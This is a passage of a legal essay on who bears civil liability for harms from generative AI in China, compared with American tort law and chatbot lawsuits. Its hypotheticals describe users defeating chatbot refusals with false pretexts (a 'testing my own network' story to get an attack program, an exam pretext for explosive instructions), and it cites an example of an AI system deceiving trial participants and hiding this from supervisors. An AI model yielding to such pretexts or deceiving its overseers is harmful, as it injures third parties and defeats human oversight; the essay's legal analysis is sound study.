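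Shen Weixing, who heads an AI law institute at Tsinghua, said the most contested point during drafting was whether rules would obstruct the industry. He defends the ordinary fault standard because companies that are not at fault are not liable under it, which keeps courts from imposing liability indiscriminately and discouraging innovation. He also makes this argument in China Daily's *Legal guidelines 'seat belt' for artificial intelligence use* (2026). Careful companies may still have to defend themselves in court, as the Hangzhou company did.

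Article 4 covers faces and voices. Anyone who generates and publishes a recognisable digital copy of a person without consent infringes that person's rights, and so does anyone who trains a system on someone's voice to produce a recognisable imitation. Newsgd's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* reports that the Beijing Internet Court had reached a similar result in April 2024, in the country's first AI voice case. Under Article 8 a victim can also ask for an injunction before judgment, and China Youth Daily reports that the court can direct it at the AI provider as well as the user.

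Article 7 applies the safe harbour to chatbots. If a model generates something that damages a person's reputation or privacy, that person can send the provider preliminary evidence and proof of identity. The provider is liable if it does not promptly stop generating the content. If a user tricked the model into producing the content, the user is liable from the start and the provider only if it ignores a notice. Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, justified this in 央视新闻's *AI生成内容侵权，责任谁来担？* (2026) ("Who Is Liable When AI-Generated Content Infringes?"). He said that output depends on training data, parameters and prompts, and that there is far too much of it for a provider to review each item in advance.

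The analogy between AI providers and platforms does not hold for losses that occur before the provider receives notice. Suppose a chatbot falsely claims that Ms Li, a dentist, has lost her licence. She loses 10,000 yuan before she finds out and another 30,000 because the provider ignores her notice for two weeks. The provider owes her the 30,000. If a user had made the claim in a video, she could recover the first 10,000 from that user, but here there is no such user, so she probably bears that loss herself. Stopping the claim is also harder, because a site can delete a video, but a model can repeat the claim in other words.

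How much this hurts people like Ms Li depends on whether Article 7 is the only basis for holding providers liable. Zhao Jingwu, a law professor at Beihang University, reads it as making providers liable only if they fail to act in time. But the court's own newspaper, People's Court Daily, reports that the Adjudication Committee did not rule out using the red-flag rule in Article 1197 against providers who ignore an obvious risk of infringement, although the Opinions contain no separate article on it. The report also mentions a case in which a court held a provider liable after its model invented a criminal charge. A company that knows its model tends to invent criminal records for real lawyers should not be able to wait for each lawyer to complain before acting.

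Claimants get the most help from the rules on evidence, the most detailed of which covers copyright. The claimant has to show that the AI generated the material and that it is substantially similar to the protected work. A developer that denies infringement must then produce evidence about its training data, its training process and how the model runs, with scientific support if necessary. Li Jian, a senior judge, explained to reporters that outsiders cannot get this evidence. In other disputes, courts must guide the parties in presenting evidence and can use technical investigators. Cheng Zijiao (2026), in *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* ("The Top Court Draws Red Lines for AI and Gives Innovation Certainty"), singles out the rule that if a party withholds documents or data without good reason, the court may accept the other side's claim that the material would have harmed the withholding party's case.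 The rule's usefulness will depend on whether judges are willing to apply it against large companies.

An open-source developer that offers code modules for free and publicly explains their functions and safety risks may avoid liability entirely, according to People's Court Daily. Shen Weixing's reason is that the developer earns nothing from the modules and cannot control how they are later used.

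The drafters deliberately left open whether AI output can have copyright and whether a developer may train on protected works without permission. They plan to guide lower courts with model cases and written answers until they can agree on a rule. Fang Jianzhong, a law professor at Hangzhou Dianzi University, wrote in Guangming Daily that the standard for judging fault and the limits of the exemptions for open and closed models also need to be more workable. A list of factors for judges to consider doesn't establish how much precaution is enough.

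### Fault, presumed fault or product liability

Chinese scholars had been arguing over the standard of liability well before the Opinions. Cheng Xiao, who has since written about AI defamation in the law journal *Caijing Faxue* (2026), calls the standard highly disputed. Wang Liming, one of the most influential civil-law scholars in China, has favoured fault as the general rule for generative AI. Zheng Zhifeng, of Southwest University of Political Science and Law, has argued for updating product liability to cover AI. Much of the disagreement is about the Hangzhou court's reasons, some of which are stronger than others.

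The court treated the chatbot as a service, relying on the Interim Measures, which regulate "services". But a ministry chose that word to decide whom it would supervise, and did not need to consider who should compensate an injured person. The Product Quality Law defines a product as something processed or made for sale, which neither clearly includes nor clearly excludes software. In Legal Daily, Sun Haoliang explains that the Opinions place AI in a physical object, such as a self-driving car, under product liability. Courts judge whether such AI is defective by its purpose, its capacity to learn and the user's degree of control. Generative AI, Sun writes, mostly produces information and does not directly injure anyone.

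The line between products and services looks arbitrary when the same model can be used in both. Suppose a model inside a plush bear tells a child that a cleaning fluid is juice, and the child drinks it. Because the bear is a physical product, its maker would probably be liable even if it was not at fault. If the same model gives the same answer through a phone app, the family has to prove that the provider was careless.

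China's test standards for generative AI weaken the argument that nobody can inspect the quality of such a service. The national standard on the security of these services, in force since November 2025, sets a minimum pass rate of 90 per cent for sampled answers to test questions. Most of the questions concern unlawful or discriminatory content, so a good score is little evidence that a chatbot gives sound medical advice, but the standard does show that a model's output can be inspected.

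The court said that providing information is usually not a high-risk activity. This is obviously right for an incorrect campus address, but it might not hold for a model that gives working instructions for an attack on a hospital network.

**The provider cannot foresee the output.** Xiao Wan, a judge of the Hangzhou court, adds that each answer is unique and nobody can fully reproduce it, whereas an ordinary product has a fixed form and function. Defenders of product liability can reasonably reply that a battery maker cannot foresee which battery will explode either, and that product liability exists so that the victim doesn't have to prove that the maker could have foreseen the explosion. The maker can estimate how often its batteries explode, and an AI company can similarly estimate how often its model gives dangerous answers.

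No-fault liability might stifle innovation, and Xiao Wan also argues that fault-based liability lets judges develop standards of care gradually as the technology changes. But this requires enough cases, and victims with small losses rarely sue. Victims bear any losses the company doesn't compensate.

Product liability would also help victims less than its defenders sometimes imply. A claimant still has to prove a defect, meaning an unreasonable danger. To decide whether a model's design is unreasonably dangerous, a court would ask what safer design was available, which is nearly the same as asking whether the company took reasonable precautions. The Product Quality Law also excuses a producer if no one could have detected the defect with the science available when the product went on the market.

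Presumed fault is the more attractive middle position. Careful companies avoid liability, but they must prove their care, and they hold the records needed to do so. Courts cannot adopt it for AI generally without a statute. Existing law already produces an odd result: a provider may face presumed fault if its chatbot reveals a lawyer's home address, but not if the chatbot invents a conviction for the same lawyer.

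### Regulatory compliance and civil fault

Regulatory compliance should count as only one piece of evidence of due care, although companies would like it to count as proof. In the hallucination case, the provider's completed security filing and assessment counted in its favour, according to CTILS, but the court also considered its warnings and technical safeguards. The assessment mostly tests for unlawful content, discrimination and similar problems, so it is weak evidence that a company guarded against the particular harm in a lawsuit. Ministry rules also set a minimum for a whole industry, and a company may know of a danger in its own model that the ministry is unaware of. Consistent with this reading, Sarah Zhao advises companies that their safeguards, technical records and handling of complaints may later affect liability.

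Breaking a rule is more damaging in court. In Guangzhou, three breaches of the Measures were enough for a finding of fault. But Article 1165 also requires that the fault caused the harm, and many regulatory breaches cause none. For example, a provider that files its algorithm a month late has broken a rule, but the delay does not cause its chatbot to defame anyone. The sensible test is whether the rule exists to protect people like the claimant from the kind of harm they suffered. By that test, the missing complaints channel in the Ultraman case is strong evidence against the provider, while the missing label is much weaker evidence.

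A claimant also benefits if the regulator has already penalised the company. Courts generally presume that the facts in an official document are true unless the other side disproves them, so a penalty decision can spare her the hardest part of the investigation. Primary-entity responsibility can therefore help her even though she could not sue the company for breaching it.

### A cyberattack with a Chinese model

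Ms Tan runs a freight company in Ningbo. A blackmailer breaks into its server and encrypts its records, and the company loses 600,000 yuan in repairs and cancelled orders. The police arrest him and find that he wrote the attack program over two evenings with a Chinese company's public chatbot. He got its help by telling it that he was testing his own network. He has no money left, so Ms Tan sues the chatbot's provider.

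She cannot use the notice rule because she learned about the chatbot only after the attack program had done its damage, when a notice would have achieved nothing. No statute sets a special standard for this harm, so the ordinary fault standard applies and she must prove four things.

1. **Her loss.** The repair bills are easy. Cancelled orders are harder, because they are purely economic losses, and she needs records showing which customers left because of the attack.
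2. **That the chatbot helped.** The blackmailer's saved conversations would show this. Without them, she needs the provider's logs, and she can ask the court to order it to produce them. If the provider refuses without good reason, the court may assume that the logs support her.
3. **That the provider was careless.** The factors in Article 3 point to the precautions it took and what was technically possible. If it had trained the model to refuse such requests, watched for suspicious accounts and tested its filters, one successful lie probably does not prove fault. If security researchers had told it two months earlier that the "my own network" story defeated its filters, and it had done nothing, she has a strong case.
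4. **That the carelessness caused the loss.** The provider will point to Article 1175 of the Civil Code, under which a third party who causes the harm bears the liability. It will also argue that the blackmailer could have downloaded a similar program elsewhere. Ms Tan has to show that he could not have carried out the attack without the chatbot's help, or at least that the help mattered. A blackmailer with no programming skills makes this much easier for her.

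Even if she wins on all four, how much she gets from the provider depends on which rule the court applies. If the court finds that the provider should have known about the misuse and applies the red-flag rule in Article 1197, the provider is jointly liable for the full 600,000 yuan. If it instead treats the crime and the provider's carelessness as separate causes under Article 1172, a provider with a 20 per cent share would pay 120,000 yuan. If the court could not determine the shares under that article, they would be equal and the provider would pay 300,000 yuan.

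Changing the standard of liability would change her case less than one might expect.

| Standard | What Ms Tan would prove | What the provider could prove in reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fault (current law) | Loss, cause and carelessness | Nothing required, though it would offer evidence of care |
| Presumed fault (needs a statute) | Loss and cause | That it took reasonable care |
| Product liability (courts would have to treat the chatbot as a product) | Loss, cause and a defect | That the science of the day could not have revealed the defect |

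Presumed fault would help her most with the third step, but she would still have to connect the provider's model to the attack under all three.

Her best evidence might be the provider's own pre-release tests. If they showed that the model could write working attack programs for people who told simple lies, and the provider released it without stronger safeguards, it could hardly claim that the risk was unforeseeable. If the provider never ran such tests, the court would have to decide whether failing to test was itself careless. Article 3 allows the court to find that it was, because testing is a precaution and is technically possible. If courts do not treat a failure to test as careless, a company that tests its models will be easier to sue than one that does not.

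## Which company is responsible: developers, service providers and unreleased models

Ms Tan could sue a single company because it had both trained and run the chatbot. Often several companies stand between a model and the person it harms.

Suppose a laboratory in Beijing trains a language model and publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training that anyone needs to run it. A start-up downloads them and trains the model further on chemistry textbooks. A tutoring company rents the start-up's version and offers it to university students through an app. Jun, who is nineteen, tells the app he is revising for an exam, gets it to explain how to make an explosive, and injures his flatmate with one.

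Under platform law, the regulator would start with the tutoring app's operator, which holds Jun's account and can close it. But the operator chose none of the training data. The start-up's extra training may have weakened the refusals that the laboratory had taught the model, and only the laboratory knows whether it tested for this kind of knowledge before publishing the model. If control justifies responsibility, each company should be held partly responsible.

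### The company that faces the public

The Interim Measures of 2023 place nearly all duties on the service provider. Article 22, as translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), defines a provider as anyone who uses generative AI technology to provide generative AI services, including through a programming interface, which lets one company's software call another's model. A provider need not have built the model, so the tutoring app clearly qualifies. The start-up probably does too, although Article 2 limits the Measures to services for the mainland public and the start-up's only customer is another company. The laboratory probably does not qualify if it only published a file.

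Article 9 makes providers responsible as "producers of online information content", the term the 2020 content rules use for people who write posts or upload videos. If the app generates unlawful text, the regulator can therefore treat the provider much as if its own staff had written it, and the provider gains little by replying that Jun asked for the text.

The April 2023 draft was stricter in some respects. The Library of Congress (2023) notes that the final text dropped a duty to collect users' real identities and a clause making providers responsible for the legitimacy of their training data sources. Article 7 still requires providers to use data and foundation models from lawful sources, which limits the effect of the second change.

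Judges are likely to treat the same company differently in a civil case. The Supreme People's Court's Opinions of September 2026, which are guidance, not a ruling, extend the notice rule to chatbots that damage someone's reputation or privacy, as if the provider were hosting someone else's words. Copyright was already unsettled. In *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任* ("Generative AI Platforms' Liability for Copyright Infringement"), Xiong Qi (2025) blames this on official documents that do not clearly separate providing content from providing a service. Xiong would keep classifying AI platforms as network service providers, but thinks that where a particular prompt reliably reproduces infringing material, the measures a platform has to take could include changing the model's parameters.

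The tutoring app could not do that, because it rents the model. For the same reason, it cannot meet two of its regulatory duties without help from the start-up and the laboratory. A provider that discovers illegal content must correct it by means such as further training (Article 14), and during an inspection it must explain where the training data came from and how the algorithm works (Article 19). The Measures do not require companies that are not themselves providers to help, so the app has to obtain that help by contract, and a small app has little bargaining power over a large laboratory.

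Regulators have partly adapted to this. Han Kun notes that services that can influence public opinion must complete either a filing or a registration. In practice, a company files its own model, while an app that only connects to a filed model needs only the lighter registration. This lets the regulator see the model underneath the app, as long as the model's maker has filed it.

### What the Measures leave out

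The third paragraph of Article 2 excludes companies, universities and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. Han Kun's comparison of the two texts shows that the final version deleted the April draft's mention of research and development from the definition of scope. The draft already covered only companies that served the public, so the deletion mattered less than the new paragraph, which made the exclusion explicit. In a separate commentary, Han Kun welcomed the exclusion for reducing the burden on companies still building models and reassuring firms that use AI only for their own office work.

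The Measures do not apply until a company opens a service to the public. They then also cover earlier stages, including how the company obtained its training data and how its staff labelled them. Whether the Measures apply therefore depends more on how a company uses its model than on the model's capabilities.

| What the company does | 2023 Measures | Other rules that may apply |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a chatbot for the mainland public | Apply | Algorithm filing and a security assessment, if the service can influence public opinion |
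| Rents its model to an app that serves the public | Apply to the app, and probably to the company | The contract between them |
| Uses the model only internally | Do not apply | Ethics review; general cybersecurity and data law |
| Publishes the weights and runs no service | Probably do not apply | Technology export rules, if foreign parties obtain the weights |
| Serves only customers abroad | Do not apply | Technology export rules; the other country's law |

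Internal use matters most for frontier AI. Suppose the laboratory finds in testing that its next model can break into company networks without human help, and the engineers keep using it for their own work. The Measures do not require the laboratory to run the test, report the result, limit which staff can use the model or guard its weights.

The ethics review rules, in force since March 2026, cover research inside companies. According to Han Kun, an ethics committee carries out the first review, and outside experts must then review three kinds of project again: systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect emotions or health, algorithms that can steer public opinion, and highly autonomous decision-making systems for safety-sensitive settings. A coding model that can attack networks fits none of these neatly, unless officials read the last category broadly. The ethics committee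 also sits within the organisation whose project it reviews.

General law still applies. If the laboratory's network is insecure and someone steals the weights, the laboratory may have breached the Cybersecurity Law, as any company with poor security might. A regulator could also summon the laboratory's executives and ask for changes, as regulators did with group livestreams, but it would first have to learn about the model from a source other than a filing.

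Publishing a model's weights creates a different gap in responsibility. A company that downloads the weights and launches a chatbot becomes the provider, with all of a provider's duties. But if a person downloads them and runs the model on their own computer, there is no provider to keep logs, receive complaints or suspend access, and the developer cannot recall the weights.

The strictest controls on weights come from trade law. In China, a company needs a licence from the provincial commerce department before transferring certain restricted technologies abroad. Han Kun warns that giving model weights to a foreign party may count as a technology export. Its examples involve licensing or deployment for foreign companies, so it is unclear whether posting weights for anyone to download would also count. These rules are meant to keep valuable technology in China, and a dangerous model that contains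 no restricted technology would not need a licence.

A heavy duty on publishers would also conflict with China's industrial policy. Just Security's *Open Questions for China's Open-Source AI Regulation* describes a comprehensive open-source strategy that has produced more than 30 million projects and whose best-known success is the AI company DeepSeek.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the main official Chinese document on the risks of advanced models themselves, rather than the services companies build on them. Government bodies drafted version 2.0 with research organisations and leading companies and released it on 15 September 2025 (Lin, 2025, *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) treats the framework as a roadmap for future standards and finds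 growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI.

The 2023 Measures handle both risks badly. Under the framework, loss of control includes a system acquiring outside resources or copying itself without permission, which could happen inside a laboratory before the public has used the model. The framework's first version, published in 2024, already gave separate guidance to developers, service providers, users in important sectors and ordinary users, so it applied to both the Beijing laboratory and the tutoring app.

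Neither version of the framework is a statute, a ministry rule or a mandatory standard, so a regulator cannot fine a developer for ignoring it. The framework may influence the standards that TC260 writes next. A judge deciding whether a company took reasonable precautions might also consult it, since it shows which dangers the industry already knew about.

### How the experts' drafts divide the duties

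Two groups of scholars have drafted AI statutes that would place binding duties on developers.

The first model law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences is available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). Under Article 24, a company would need a permit before developing or offering anything on the draft's negative list. The company would have to be a legal person established in China with a Chinese citizen in charge, and show that it had safety staff, controllable safeguards and an emergency plan. The regulator would normally decide within 45 days. A company that went ahead without a permit could be fined up to 4 per cent of its previous year's revenue.

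The draft leaves the contents of the list to the regulator, so its effect depends on what the regulator includes. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which organised the translation, called the draft hazy on this point in DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023). The list would also consist of "products and services", so it is uncertain whether it could include a model that a company never intends to sell.

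The draft is more specific about what happens after an incident. Under Article 34, the tutoring app would have to tell the developers what had happened, and they would have to evaluate the problem immediately. If it arose during development, they would have to warn the other providers and suspend the product until they had fixed it. This would improve on the 2023 Measures, which contain no duty to pass warnings along the chain. Suspension works for a model that the laboratory runs on its own servers but not for copies already on other people's computers.

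Developers of foundation models, meaning large models that others adapt for many uses, would have further duties under Article 43. They would have to set up a supervisory body made up mainly of outsiders and stop serving customers who seriously broke the law.

The team has since revised its text twice. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) kept the negative list, as did version 3.0, which was released on 29 March 2025, according to Legal Daily. The newest version gives companies more protection. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, describes a safe harbour from liability for generative AI and incentives for open source. MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* reports a proposal to clarify when developers may train open-source models on copyrighted work. Version 3.0 also protects whistleblowers,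 which could matter a great deal for internal models, since employees are often the only people who know what such a model can do.

The other group, whose members include Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law, published its draft in March 2024. The year before, Zhang had argued for regulating generative AI in layers, with different rules for the foundation model, the specialised model built on it and the service that reaches the user. In Jun's case, these layers correspond to the laboratory, the start-up and the app.

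The draft *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) defines "critical AI" to include foundation models above a certain level of computing power, parameters and use (Article 50). Developers and providers of critical AI would have to name a person in charge of safety, assess the risks at least once a year, report to the regulator and keep an emergency plan. Article 77, which comes closest of these provisions to a rule about frontier AI, adds duties for developers of general-purpose AI, defined as AI with broad cognitive abilities that people can apply in many fields. They would have to align it with human values, assess its safety regularly and report the results.

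| | Model law 1.0 (2023) | Scholars' draft (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to develop | Needed for anything on the negative list | Needed only where another law or regulation requires it |
| Large foundation models | Risk management, outside supervision, yearly public report | Yearly assessment, named safety head, emergency plan |
| Fault | Developer and provider can escape liability by proving they were not at fault | Provider of critical AI must prove it was not at fault; other providers are liable if they breached their duties |
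| Research | Included | Excluded |
| Free open-source AI | No exclusion | Excluded |
| Highest fine | 50 million yuan or 4 per cent of revenue | 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of turnover |

The model law's rule on fault is milder than it looks. Article 66 makes a developer or provider liable if it has failed to fulfil its obligations, so the injured flatmate would apparently have to show a breach before the company had to disprove fault. Under the scholars' draft, the victim of a critical AI system would not need to show a breach. But that rule applies only to the provider, and the draft does not settle whether a small tutoring app provides "critical AI" just because it runs on a large model.

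If it does not, Jun would be liable to his flatmate under Article 86 as a user at fault, and a developer or provider that had neglected its duties would bear "corresponding" liability. Courts and scholars have disagreed over that word since the E-Commerce Law, so the flatmate might recover a share from the app or everything.

Under Article 90, the provider of a foundation model would be jointly liable if it did nothing when it knew, or should have known, that a company or user downstream was using the model to break the law. This would not apply to open-source models. The laboratory published its model's weights, so it would owe the flatmate nothing under this article. If it had instead rented the model to the start-up and ignored warnings about explosives, it could owe him the full amount.

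Article 95 goes further and removes "free and open-source AI" from the law. Read literally, it would exempt the largest open model in China from every duty on critical and general-purpose AI. The drafters may not have intended this, since Article 90 would hardly need its own exception if all open models were outside the law. Perhaps that exception is for companies that charge for an open model. The question is hard to answer because the draft never defines open source. Kazeeva criticises the European Union's AI Act for the same omission.

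There are sensible reasons for the exemption. Publishers of free models earn nothing from each use, and outsiders can examine a published model in ways they cannot examine a closed one. For a frontier model, though, the exemption would make publication the option with the lightest legal burden, even if a published model is the hardest to withdraw if it proves dangerous. A threshold would solve most of this problem by letting small open models stay exempt while requiring the developer of a model above the critical level to test it before publishing.

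Article 95 also excludes "AI scientific research activities", again without defining the term. A university thesis clearly qualifies. If a company training a frontier model for internal use also qualified, the draft would leave the same gap as the 2023 Measures, and Article 77 would in practice apply only from release. The model law avoids this problem by requiring permits for development, but this gives officials a veto over research.

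*人工智能应用责任的主体识别与归责设计* ("Identifying the Responsible Party and Designing Liability for AI Applications") argues that the developer should not be the first party liable. It proposes giving victims a single party to claim from, usually a provider or user. Liability would be no-fault for high-risk AI, with presumed fault for limited-risk AI and ordinary fault for low-risk AI. This would suit Jun's flatmate, who could not be expected to trace the model back to Beijing. It would do less to prevent harm unless the app's provider could recover money from the company whose mistake caused it. When someone runs downloaded weights at home, the developer may be the only company to claim from.

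### How far national legislation has got

The State Council announced in 2023 that it would work towards an AI law. Members of both drafting teams contributed to Yang, Zhang and colleagues' 2024 symposium, *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* ("An AI Law: Necessity and Feasibility"). Its editors wrote that most scholars now wanted to speed up legislation but still disagreed about its aims, structure and specific rules. In *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* ("What Kind of AI Law Does China Need?"), Zhang Linghan (2024) called for a law that promotes development and sets out general provisions, with details added gradually. If the legislature took that advice, the statute might name the developer as a duty holder but leave the developer's duties to later rules.

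By mid-2026 China had not yet begun drafting an AI law. A June 2026 essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century* took it as settled that China would step up research on AI legislation and then draft a law. Wang Yi (2026), of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, was still arguing for a dedicated statute in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* ("Rebuilding the Purpose of AI Legislation around Trust"). Wang's reason was that rules scattered across many laws overlap and leave gaps.

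Official policy seems to favour rules for individual sectors first. *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (China Daily, 2026) is an interview with the legal scholars Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin, who expect a comprehensive law once "the necessary conditions are in place". Over the next three to five years, they want legislation to define the responsibilities of developers, providers and users clearly. They would also move the rules on algorithm registration and security assessment into higher-level law when appropriate. These are the scholars' own views, but according to the newspaper's introduction, China intends to speed up AI legislation. Developers of frontier models may therefore wait several years for duties of their own.

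### When the car is driving

Sector legislation has begun to move responsibility from users to makers. On 25 August 2026 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress began its first reading of a revised Road Traffic Safety Law that includes a chapter on autonomous vehicles. Under the draft, if a car breaks a traffic rule while its autonomous-driving function is on, the manufacturer or importer would be responsible for handling the violation, according to Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

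Suppose Mrs He is reading in the back while her car drives itself, and it runs a red light. Fining her would make little sense, since she chose neither the speed nor the moment to brake. The manufacturer designed the system that made those choices and can correct it in every car it has sold. The draft treats driver-assistance functions separately, because a person using one is still driving.

The rule covers only traffic violations, and the draft deals with insurance separately. If the car had hit a cyclist, the cyclist would still have needed the compensation rules, which for AI in a physical product are those on product liability. The Standing Committee normally reads a bill three times, so the wording may change.

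Cars are also an easier case than language models. The vehicle's records can show whether the function was on, and the traffic code already defines a red-light violation. Jun's misleading question and the model's answer both contributed to the result. No comparable code lists what a general model must never do, apart from the rules on unlawful content.

A lawmaker could still borrow two features of the draft. First, it names the importer, so the authorities have a company to deal with in China when the manufacturer is abroad. A Chinese firm that builds its service on a foreign model could fill the same role. Second, it names one company, even if the carmaker bought its driving software from another firm. The authorities can go to the carmaker, which then has to settle the matter with its supplier. In Jun's case, such a rule would need to name the laboratory, because a tutoring app cannot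 retrain the model.

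## Developers' duty of care in American and European law, compared with the Chinese duties

An American court could hear a claim by Jun's flatmate against the laboratory even if no statute mentioned developers. Under the law of negligence, people can sue whoever carelessly put them at foreseeable risk, even if several companies stand in between. Negligence is part of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which varies by state in America and is set out in national codes in European countries. California, New York and the European Union have also written duties specifically for developers of the most capable models, which work quite differently from negligence.

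### What negligence requires

A claimant has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a loss the law recognises. In an American trial, the judge decides whether a duty existed and a jury usually decides whether the defendant took reasonable care.

The duty limits who can sue. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad*, a New York case of 1928, railway guards pushed a man onto a moving train and made him drop a parcel, which turned out to contain fireworks. The explosion knocked over scales further along the platform, injuring Mrs Palsgraf. The court held that the guards owed her no duty, because nobody could have foreseen that pushing this man would endanger her.

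Chinese judges use the phrase "duty of care" mainly when they decide whether a defendant was at fault, which corresponds to the American question of breach. They use other rules, such as those on causation, to exclude remote victims.

The best-known test for breach comes from Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*. Several barges broke loose in New York harbour, and one sank with its cargo after a tanker's propeller holed it. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have saved the barge, but its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, so nobody knew it was leaking. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if B is less than P times L. By that test the barge should have had an attendant aboard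 during working hours, so its owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year that someone will use a company's chatbot to break into a clinic and cause 30 million dollars of damage. A filter that costs 200,000 dollars a year would cut the chance to 1 per cent. That reduces the expected damage by 300,000 dollars a year, so a company that does without the filter is careless. Having staff read every suspicious conversation would cost 5 million dollars a year and lower the chance further, to 0.2 per cent. That reduces the expected damage by only another 240,000 dollars, so reasonable care does not require it.

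If the possible damage were 30 billion dollars, the same staff would save an average of 240 million a year, and the company would clearly have to hire them. Whether the developer of a frontier model must take a precaution therefore depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. Juries rarely do this arithmetic, but lawyers on both sides argue about the probability of harm, its size and the cost of preventing it. In 2026, China's Supreme People's Court gave judges a list of factors that includes potential risks and possible precautions, but not the formula.

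### The chatbot lawsuits

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Character Technologies, which ran the companion-chatbot app Character.AI, argued that it owed the boy no duty, that its app was a service rather than a product, and that the constitutional protection of free speech barred the claims.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She reasoned that the company had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She also held that the app was a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The Hangzhou court in the hallucination case treated the whole chatbot as a service. Conway's approach is more precise,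 because anyone can inspect a defect such as a missing age check, whatever the chatbot writes.

Garcia also sued Google, alleging that it had supplied the language model and computing power and had helped build them into the app. According to AI Laws, the judge let the claim against Google proceed on the theory that it had made a component of a defective product. On that theory, the flatmate would have a fair case against the start-up that trained the model on chemistry textbooks. His case against the laboratory would be weaker if it had only published a file and taken no part in what others built.

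The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury heard the case. The case ended in October, three days after Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy protection. By 25 October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026). Character Technologies, once worth a billion dollars according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), may be unable to pay later victims in full.

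OpenAI faces a larger group of cases, with 33 coordinated suits before San Francisco judge Ethan Schulman. A central question is again whether the chatbot is a product or a service, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In one of the first suits, the parents of a teenager, Adam Raine, alleged that OpenAI already used its technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do so for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In Hand's terms, they were arguing that B was close to zero because the tool already existed. A jury could well accept such an argument. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta negligent in designing Instagram, as Sarah Zhao notes.

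Evidence that a company knew about one danger may not prove that it knew about another. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a separate wrongful-death suit against OpenAI. He observed that the risks known to the defendants may differ between self-harm and harm to others, the Daily Journal reported.

The suits over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, concern harm to others. In suits described by Michigan Public (2026), the families claim that OpenAI had flagged the alleged shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but did not tell the police. According to Fortune's (2026) report on a parallel claim in a Canadian court, the shooter got around a ban by using a second account. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that another thirty people who had been at the school sued in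 San Francisco in September.

American law imposes no general duty to warn the police about a stranger, so the families must persuade the court that a special reason creates one. In China, Article 14 of the 2023 Measures requires a provider that discovers a user doing something illegal to act against the account, keep records and report to the authorities. This duty might have prevented a shooting, but it also covers users whose only offence is political. A Chinese family suing the provider would still have to prove fault, though the unreported conversation would be strong evidence.

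Eight American state attorneys general also filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida had sued in June. They mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims of safety (Bernard and Hendrix 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*), and Iowa added a count about testing autonomous agents. The states can rely on what OpenAI told the public instead of proving that the chatbot caused a particular death.

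### Can lawsuits prevent a catastrophe?

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that tort law could give developers enough reason to avoid catastrophic harm if courts or legislators changed the rules on damages. A developer keeps the profit from a risky release while other people bear most of the risk. Compensation corrects this for ordinary accidents but not for a catastrophe, because the damages would bankrupt the company or the courts might no longer be functioning. A developer can lose at most its own value, so it has too little reason to avoid harms a hundred times larger.

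Weil would make companies pay punitive damages for near misses. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial tricks 100 people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. Each person suffers $100,000 in harm, so ordinary damages total $10 million. The jury also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. Weil would divide that $2 billion among the participants, giving each $20 million in punitive damages.

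Weil would add no-fault liability, which American lawyers call strict liability. He argues that reasonable care requires only established safety practices, and since nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems safe, developers need a reason to look for new methods. He would also require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that couldn't persuade an insurer to cover a system would need enough capital of its own to deploy it. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil suggests paying part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund.

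Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, whose article Weil was answering, see tort law as useful but secondary, mostly filling gaps until regulation arrives. They doubt that it can deal with very large harms, and they worry that strict liability would hinder innovation and court doctrine would change too slowly. Weil answers that a statute could announce the new rules in advance, since companies change their behaviour when they expect to be held liable. He also thinks regulators must estimate the same probabilities as a jury, but earlier and with less information.

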